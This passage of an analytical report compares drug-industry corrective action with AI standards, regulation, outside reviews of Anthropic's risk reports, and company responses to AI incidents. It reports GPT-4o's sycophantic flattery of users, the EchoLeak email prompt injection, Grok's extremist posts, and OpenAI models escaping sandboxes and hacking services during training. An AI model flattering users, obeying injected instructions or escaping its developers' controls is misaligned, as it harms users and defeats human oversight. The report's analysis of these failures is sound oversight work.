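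England's National Health Service has tried changing the method of investigation instead. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven RCAs from a mental health trust with seven investigations the trust carried out after replacing RCA with a systems-based approach. The newer reports involved families more and scored better for systems thinking. But 89 per cent of their remedies were in the weakest category, which includes training and policy updates, compared with 82 per cent before. The number of remedies per report rose from about eight to 19. That increase may not be progress, because *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health service staff, warns that large numbers of weak recommendations strain the system and often lead to little or no change.

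Seven reports on each side is a very small sample, and the newer reports were all about homicides or other non-accidental deaths, which may be harder to prevent through design. Still, the study somewhat supports the foundation's emphasis on action, since better analysis did not lead to stronger remedies. It does not show whether RCA2 itself reduces harm. When Kellogg and colleagues published their study in 2017, no trial had tested RCA or the solutions it produced.

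### How far this applies to drug plants

Drug plants probably share the hospitals' preference for weak remedies. Hospital teams choose training and reminders even when they appear to be trying to prevent the next accident, so a drug plant that responds to contamination with retraining isn't necessarily hiding anything. A team can usually order training itself, while a new filling line needs money from senior management. The hierarchy of actions also fits drug plants well. Under it, the retraining in FDA's letter to K.C. Pharmaceuticals was a weak action, and redesigning the line would have been a strong one.

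Strong actions should be easier to design in drug plants than in hospitals. Challinor and colleagues point out that engineering controls suit stable hazards and standardised processes, which are rare in mental health care. A filling line repeats the same operation thousands of times a day, so the low share of strong actions in hospitals may understate what a plant could achieve.

Drug plants can also measure their results more exactly than hospitals. A manufacturer can test a surface or a batch against a fixed limit, whereas a hospital often has to decide whether the illness or the care caused a patient's decline. The inspector general of the US health department found in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm too narrowly. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance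 systems* reports that, of 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. A fall in reported accidents may therefore mean only that staff are recording fewer of them. Rare contamination of sterile drugs is also difficult to detect, but most drug plants have less excuse than a hospital for not knowing whether a fix has worked.

Hospitals and drug makers also face different sanctions. Hospitals must report certain harmful events to the authorities, but the inspector general's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported few of the events they had recorded. The threat of an FDA import ban gives a foreign drug maker a reason to pay for a new filling line, but also a reason to blame an operator instead of admitting a design fault. Hospital teams recommend weak remedies even without such a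 threat, so a more lenient regulator alone would probably not lead drug firms to choose stronger ones.

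## What an AI management-system certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, came out in December 2023 and applies to any organisation that makes, sells or uses AI. Its clause on corrective action requires most of the CAPA cycle that drug makers follow, including a review of whether the fix worked. The clause differs from the drug rule mainly in what triggers corrective action, what the firm must record and who checks the result.

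### The clause on corrective action

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the international standard unchanged. Clause 10.2 requires a firm to control and correct any nonconformity and deal with its consequences. The firm must then determine what caused the nonconformity and whether similar ones exist or could occur, so that it can evaluate whether it needs to remove the causes. It must also take any action needed, review whether the action was effective, and change the management system if necessary.

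Suppose a company supplies chatbots that answer shoppers' questions about returns. It tests them monthly and requires at least 98 per cent of the answers to agree with each shop's written policy. After an update to the model, one shop's score falls to 93 per cent and customers complain. The company restores the old model, which is a correction, and compensates shoppers who relied on wrong answers. Its engineers find that the update used an outdated policy document. They replace the document, look for the same mistake in other shops' chatbots, and repeat the test over the following months. Together, these steps would meet every part of the clause.

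If the company had not set the 98 per cent requirement, or any other requirement for accuracy, it could have received the same complaints without being sure it had a nonconformity. An auditor could argue that there was one, because the definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied". But the company sets most of the specific requirements itself, and its AI objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable". Liu describes a similar case, in which a hospital sepsis model performed poorly without breaching any requirement on the manufacturer.

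The clause also requires little documentation. The firm must keep evidence of the nature of the nonconformity, the actions it took and the results of any corrective action. The list doesn't include the causes or how the firm found them, though an auditor can still ask about them because the clause requires the firm to determine the causes. A log entry that read "wrong answers after update; previous version restored; test passed" would arguably contain everything on the list, even though it describes only a correction.

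The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which a firm does what it planned and achieves the results it planned. An auditor should look for both, but as in drug plants, it is much easier to document that the firm did what it planned.

### Line by line against the drug rule

The table compares clause 10.2 with 21 CFR 211.192, the paragraph of US regulation that requires drug makers to investigate failures.

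| | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | Drug rule, 21 CFR 211.192 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A requirement not fulfilled | An unexplained discrepancy, or a batch that fails its specification |
| Routine review | None in this clause | The quality unit reviews every batch's records before release |
| Immediate response | Control and correct the problem, deal with the consequences | Not covered in this paragraph |
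| Cause | Determine the causes | Investigate thoroughly |
| Breadth of search | Similar nonconformities that exist or could occur | Other batches and drugs that may share the fault |
| Action | Any action needed, appropriate to the effects | "Followup", which FDA interprets as corrective and preventive action |
| Effectiveness | Review the effectiveness of any corrective action | Not mentioned; FDA guidance asks for it |
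| Record | Nature of the problem, actions, results | Written record of the investigation, with conclusions and follow-up |
| Outside check | A certification body, if the firm hires one | FDA investigators |

The AI standard is the more demanding text on effectiveness, because a certified company that never checked whether its fixes worked would breach it. But the clause does not specify what the review should consist of or how long it should last.

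The drug rule is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about when an investigation has to start. Every batch has a specification, and the quality unit must review the records before the batch leaves the plant, so a failure is hard to miss by accident. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a department that reviews the test results for every new version of a model and can block its release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to make someone responsible for the management system's conformity and for reporting on its performance, but it does not require anyone to have the power to block a release.

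The drug rule also requires manufacturers to put their conclusions in writing. FDA could challenge CareFusion's reasoning about its sealing material because the reasoning was in the file. If an AI company keeps only the minimum record, an auditor has much less to challenge.

### Controls a firm can leave out

The standard has an annex of controls, which are specific measures such as logging a system's activity or checking the quality of its data. A firm decides which controls it needs to address its risks and lists them in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out.

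Several of these controls concern incidents. One is a process for reporting concerns about the firm's role in an AI system, another is a way for users and other affected people to report harm, and a third is a plan for telling users about incidents. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if only one has a way for outsiders to report harm. The statement of applicability would show this, so a customer should ask for it as well as the certificate.

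The Bureau of Indian Standards text also includes guidance on how to carry out each control. For reported concerns, it recommends anonymity, protection from reprisals and investigators with the power to resolve what they find. This is sensible, especially because so many of the failures in the drug letters were visible to people working in the plant. But a firm doesn't have to follow the guidance or explain why it didn't.

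Other parts of the standard are mandatory and could help with recurring faults. The firm must audit itself at planned intervals, and its top management must review trends in nonconformities and corrective actions. A manager who saw that the chatbots had given outdated answers in March, July and November would have reason to doubt the first two fixes. At Jabil, by contrast, investigators treated recurring mould as a first occurrence.

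### What the auditor certifies

The certificate covers the company's management system. An auditor checks whether the company has the required processes and follows them, but the standard does not require the auditor to run the company's models. If the chatbot company's test used easy questions, the auditor could find a complete record of excellent scores. An auditor with technical knowledge might question the test, but could still accept it if the company had followed its own procedure for choosing tests.

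*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. In that case, the standard defines "top management" as the people in charge of that department. A certificate that covers only a company's customer-support tools would therefore provide no evidence about the team that trains its models.

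According to the AIQI Consortium, a company that is not yet fully operational may be able to get certified if it can show evidence of its procedures and governance. Such a company might have no incidents to repair, in which case the auditor would have no finished corrective actions to examine and would base the certificate on a procedure that nobody had used on a real failure.

Sprinto, which sells compliance software, describes three levels of audit finding in its guide *Addressing non-conformities*. An observation is advice, a minor nonconformity is an isolated gap that the firm usually has 90 days to close, and a major nonconformity is a systemic failure that blocks certification. These findings are about the management system, so they don't always match the severity of AI incidents. An incident that harmed many people might produce no finding if the company followed its procedures, and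 a missing internal audit could be a major nonconformity even if it hurt nobody.

Ninety days is also a short time in which to show that a fix has worked. A company that updates its model every week would release about 13 updates in that time, too few to show that a rare fault is gone. The auditor could close the finding because the company had carried out its plan, but should not treat that as strong evidence that the fault is gone.

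The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or changes the underlying technology. Retraining is one of the most common ways to fix a model, but the company has to design its own effectiveness check, and an auditor has no agreed method to compare it with.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors must know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Without this knowledge, an auditor with twenty years' experience in factory quality systems may be good at finding missing signatures but unable to judge whether a company has tested a model properly.

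Auditors in Gujarat apparently knew how to measure pollution but often did not do it, so more competent auditors would not have solved the main problem there. ISO/IEC 42006 still lets the company choose its certifier and pay for the audit. It has no equivalent of the random rechecks that Duflo and colleagues used, and accreditors do not routinely repeat a certification body's audits.

Large AI companies already hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced its first in November 2024, covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the American certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system. Amazon's announcement is more useful to customers in one respect, because it lists the services covered, and someone using a different Amazon AI product would know that the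 first certificate did not apply to it.

### The case the certifiers make

The certification body DNV argues that companies need to close a "trust gap" between the people who develop AI and the people who use it. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* recommends ISO/IEC 42001 because a structured approach makes companies think before they act and keep assessing the results. It places the standard in a "pyramid of assurance", with well-run processes as the foundation for trustworthy AI systems. DNV also argues that companies need a process for dealing with surprises, because nobody can predict every outcome when designing an AI system.

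The argument for having a management system is reasonable. A company with no log of its failures can't notice when one recurs, and a company where nobody is responsible for incidents will probably handle them badly. The injury research by Viswanathan and colleagues suggests that a management standard can improve the outcome it targets, but employers had long known how to measure injuries, so the result may not carry over to AI.

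The standard states that a conforming organisation can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability for its role with respect to AI systems. DNV goes further and says the standard's aims include demonstrating the trustworthiness of a company's "AI systems and processes". A responsible company can still release a model that fails, but a buyer who reads DNV's version could easily take the certificate as a judgement on the model.

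Certification is also useful in sales. *ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the British certification body BSI, says companies can use certification to turn a commitment to responsible AI into "credible evidence" and to present their credentials in tenders. BSI states that more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification, and it features Miro, which makes online whiteboard software, as one of the first software companies to achieve it. BSI also offers training and a pre-audit assessment. None of this is improper, but companies that certify mainly to win tenders may gain less from it, as late adopters of ISO 9000 did.

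### Legal duties in the European Union

A company with a voluntary certificate must still meet any legal requirements. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its most detailed rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or work as safety components in medical devices. Article 17 requires providers of these systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing the AI system, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents.

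Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately take corrective action. This includes withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system, as well as making it comply. In ISO's vocabulary, withdrawing a system is only a correction rather than a corrective action. The provider must also investigate the causes if the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

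Article 73 generally requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, with shorter limits of ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful because retraining a faulty model soon after an accident may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

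These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

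A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers, provided the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, notes that the standard of the same name is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, but that it does not replace laws or regulations. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create the presumption. European standards bodies have instead drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system in Article 17.

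The EU AI Act needs a separate standard because it and ISO/IEC 42001 cover different things. The AIQI Consortium says that ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about organisational practices, while the Act covers the safety of individual AI systems. DNV also acknowledges that the Act has a "marked product focus". A certified company will have done some of the preparation for Article 17 of the Act, but it can't use the certificate as proof that it complies.

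### Legal duties in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The law does not require the developer to identify the cause in that report or to show later that the cause has been eliminated.

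New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Both states' laws cover only severe incidents at the largest developers, so the chatbot company with the outdated returns policy would not have to report anything.

The developer also decides much of what a published framework promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a compliance framework weaker than its own safety policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company that can be fined for breaking its legal promises has a reason to keep them modest. But an auditor who checks the company only against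 its framework will then find few violations, much as an ISO auditor will if the company has set itself easy requirements.

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and until then outside reviews of these companies are largely voluntary.

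### A review of the argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what an outside reviewer can examine besides a management system. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, breaks the case for low risk into eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small. The section also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as the models detecting tests more often than Anthropic believes.

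In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's feedback, METR made only minor wording changes and some improvements to its methodology.

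The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A drug plant might similarly be judged safe because its products were too weak to hurt anyone, even if it was poorly cleaned. On this reasoning, the reviewers' conclusion could stop being true with the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic's procedures stayed the same.

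Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could accept the company's conclusion, reject much of its argument and explain where the argument was weak. An ISO certificate can't convey a result like this. The auditor decides only whether the system conforms, and the public rarely sees the reasons.

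Reviewers can also return to a case after the company has revised it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent in March, and published its views on both. This gave readers some evidence of how the company responded to criticism, although the revision was to a document. In a separate review, METR (2026) originally concluded that a February report on AI that automates research and development did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

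### How much the reviewer can see and publish

METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, for a later review of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably could not have reached such a specific disagreement from the public report alone.

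Alongside that review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors, and the assessment discloses this. METR could still share its main conclusions and indicate which kinds of evidence were missing. Outsiders have to take its judgement partly on trust, but they know much more about its basis than they would from a certificate.

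According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. These terms are better than those of the October review. A company's veto is a problem even if unused, because readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews of other companies never appeared.

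Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even embedded METR staff can't do the job of a regulator. Gyges says METR has too few people and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. These are fair objections to treating METR as a substitute for FDA. They apply less to its reviews, in which METR repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments in public. In the earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

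In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A drug inspector can swab a valve and compare the result with a limit, but AI certifiers have no similar limit. They can therefore audit a company's procedures more easily than its results, which helps explain why the available certificate is for a management system. Cotra would prefer companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

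Either kind of check may miss what the company has missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. An eleven-month fault can begin and end between two yearly ISO audits.

But preparing for an outside reviewer can itself expose a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The search missed a set of records that contained another incident. Staff found those records in August while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An ISO auditor who asked for the underlying records might have prompted the same discovery, but the log of known nonconformities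 would not have included the incident.

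## How AI companies have responded to incidents

After an AI incident, news articles most often report that someone is investigating or that a court or regulator has acted. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) examined 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almost three-quarters of the entries came from the OECD monitor.

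The researchers used one news article per entry. A language model listed the steps anyone had reportedly taken after the incident, then gave the entry up to five labels from a list of 32. It found no such step in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. The table covers the 6,893 entries that received labels. An entry can count in several rows. The ranges reflect differences between the three databases.

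| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting, disabling or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Disclosing or reporting the incident was about as common as investigating it. Popchanovska and colleagues classify withdrawing a system under "Corrective & Restrictive Actions", but in drug regulation it is only a correction, not a corrective action. None of the 32 labels is specifically for checking whether a fix worked, although testing or monitoring could include this.

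The label for investigations is also broad. After Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, for example, the company revoked the access token and completed an investigation into the potential impact, which is a separate question from why the exposure happened. A third of entries report an investigation, but companies may have looked for the cause in fewer cases than that, and found it in fewer still.

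### What the record leaves out

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their data describe publicly reported responses, which may include promises nobody kept. They did not verify that anyone carried out a response or that it reduced harm. Their extraction method makes this problem somewhat worse, because it can record a company's claim to have fixed something as a fix. When a second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles, it judged 87 per cent of them faithful, and most of the errors came from dropping a hedge or an attribution.

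Using the first article linked to each incident also limits the data. Early reports usually appear before a company has finished investigating, and almost always before it could know whether a fix has lasted. The data therefore capture corrections much better than corrective actions. The press rarely reports engineering work inside a company but does report lawsuits and fines, so technical responses probably make up a larger share of the total than the table suggests.

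Denial is probably more common than 3 or 4 per cent. Journalists report explicit public denials, but they seldom have anything to write about when a company says nothing or delays its answer. A company can also deny a problem and still act on it. In 2023, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, but said it believed it complied with European privacy law. It later corrected several of the violations and resumed the service.

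Some individual cases are more informative than the percentages. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors and eventually corrected more than half of them. In January 2023 it told staff it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, but only the airline's promise to update the chatbot could help prevent the same error for later passengers.

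The same failure has recurred among lawyers who filed briefs citing nonexistent cases generated by AI tools. A judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In Utah, a law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared a filing. In California, a judge asked the lawyers to explain the errors, and their revised brief still contained false citations. These responses punished or warned the people involved, much as a drug plant retrains an operator, but did not change the tools. Popchanovska and colleagues cite research in which AI tools from two major legal publishers each fabricated information in more than 17 per cent of queries. Lawyers who hear about the New York fine may check more carefully, but others will still use the same tools under the same deadlines.

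### What an investigator would need

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and points out that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning. One method it cites uses language models to infer possible causes from published reports. This can suggest hypotheses but can't recover facts that the company did not disclose.

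The number of recurrences depends on definitions that nobody has settled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that comes back is one incident or several. The European Commission's draft reporting form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An incident may therefore be reported as ended while its cause remains.

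Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe how to better investigate incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a bank account. They look for causes in how the developer built the system, the circumstances it encountered, and the agent's errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. An investigator would need the agent's activity logs, a record of every change to the system, and details of the tools it used.

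EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. Microsoft patched it after researchers reported it. Outsiders could tell that Copilot's defences had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs, and outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's was adequate without the logs and a description of the patch.

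Public categories can hide such differences. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and one after it misread a stop sign. A database might file both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes. The second would then look like a failed fix, even if the company had fully repaired the braking. Citations under drug rule 211.192 have the same weakness.

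AI companies can also lack the records they need to investigate an incident. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. These limits protect privacy, but a customer who complains after six weeks may find that nobody can reconstruct what happened. CareFusion, by contrast, could still inspect retained samples of its earlier lots after FDA challenged its investigation.

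Companies hold most of the information about how they responded, so their own accounts are the best available evidence about particular incidents. Three cases have enough detail to examine what the company did to contain the problem, what cause it named, how widely it searched, what it changed, how it checked the result and whether the problem came back.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

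OpenAI contained the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A drug maker recalling a batch could not replace every tablet in patients' homes within a day.

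In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin". He much preferred the one OpenAI published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good post-mortem after a computer outage.

That longer account described how several changes had combined, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an "early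 assessment", which was sensible because it had begun the rollback only four days earlier.

OpenAI also said it had released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no specific test for it before release. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

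The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model sycophantic. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. FDA's draft guidance warns drug plants about tests that can only support the initial hypothesis, and this trial was close to being such a test.

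OpenAI's changes to its procedures covered more than sycophancy. It promised to block launches over problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality, even if it could not measure them exactly. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try models earlier, and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

It is less clear whether OpenAI looked back far enough. It restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which fixes the problem only if that version was sound. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, notes that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the April update made the problem much worse. In its 2 May account, OpenAI called the earlier version more balanced but reported no comparison of sycophancy across its five previous major updates. A drug plant that traced contamination to its latest batch would have to test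 earlier batches too.

The sycophancy tests are probably the strongest of the promised measures, because they will run even if staff forget the April 2025 incident. The promise to heed testers' doubts is weaker, because it depends on managers making the right decision the next time testers have doubts about a model with good metrics, and in April 2025 they made the wrong one. OpenAI set no deadline for any of these measures and no level of sycophancy that would count as success. The National Patient Safety Foundation asks hospitals to set both a deadline and a measure of success.

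OpenAI could not have reported a lasting result so soon after the rollback. At the end of July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) tried to compare the company's public statements with its actions. It relied on publicly reported information, whereas an FDA investigator can ask for a manufacturer's files.

Some evidence suggests that a related problem persisted. Popchanovska and colleagues cite a separate statement in which OpenAI admitted that its model had sometimes missed signs that users were delusional or emotionally dependent. Whether that counts as a recurrence depends on how the fault is defined. OpenAI removed the unusually flattering update in a day, but if the fault was the model's tendency to tell vulnerable people what they want to hear, the rollback returned users to a milder form of it.

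### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clearer test of whether fixing one incident prevents the next. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in its system prompt that, in xAI's words, directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic".

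xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. It undertook to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. These were reasonable measures against the cause xAI had named. Compulsory review is harder to evade than a reminder to follow the rules, and publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction.

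Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. xAI removed posts and apologised. It traced the behaviour to an update, live for about 16 hours, to code upstream of the chatbot. Old instructions in that code had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. xAI deleted the code and said it had restructured the system.

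The May fix did not prevent the July incident. In both cases, a change to the instructions surrounding the model altered its public behavior, and xAI did not catch the effect before release. xAI could fairly reply that the causes differed, since an employee evaded review in May and the July incident involved outdated code. But either reviewers passed the July update or the new checks did not cover that code, and both possibilities suggest that the cause xAI named in May was too narrow to protect it from the next faulty instruction.

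A broader corrective action would have been to test Grok's answers after every change to its instructions, whatever part of the system the change came from. Running a few hundred politically sensitive test questions before release might have caught both problems. The tests would have needed to include hostile user posts, because the July instructions apparently did the most harm when Grok had extremist content to echo.

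Closing one route to failure left the others open, as it did with the wrong lenses that reached two cataract patients. Monitoring may still have shortened the July incident. It lasted sixteen hours, which is a long time for a chatbot posting in public but far less than the four years Sun took to begin replacing worn parts at Halol.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced protocols that it said would prevent it from losing control of models during training. When it announced these measures in August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold.

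OpenAI also had a written procedure for responding to incidents, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. The procedure should be judged by whether OpenAI learned enough from the July incident to prevent another. The July incident itself is not evidence against the procedure, because a response procedure isn't meant to prevent the first incident.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot service.

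OpenAI stopped the run. It then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The other runs had not necessarily failed, but they might have shared the weakness. FDA asks for an equally broad response when a plant has a faulty cleaning procedure.

OpenAI named a gap in its network controls as the cause and identified the mistaken belief behind that gap. In its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, OpenAI had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Writing down the assumption about internet access let OpenAI see exactly which part of its argument had failed. An FDA investigator would probably also ask why the company's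 own testing had not found the gap before the agent did.

OpenAI said that before resuming training it would confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's protections. Announcing these conditions in advance made it harder for the company to choose an easier test of success later. Checking the known gap shows whether the repair worked, and red-teaming may reveal gaps nobody has used yet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

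During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines include a section on investigating incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions.

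Later in October, OpenAI said it would no longer allow frontier models any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On 18 November it set out its precautions for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞 (2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*), a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

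Removing the connection is a stronger action than telling staff to watch it more closely, and it would presumably fall in the top group of the hospital ranking of remedies. However, the agent that escaped in September was already supposed to be working offline, from a stored copy of the web. The improvement therefore depends on whether the new arrangement physically lacks a route to the internet or just blocks the route more carefully. The automatic stop and the 35-second limit are containment measures. They would reduce the damage from another escape but would not shorten the time between an escape and its detection.

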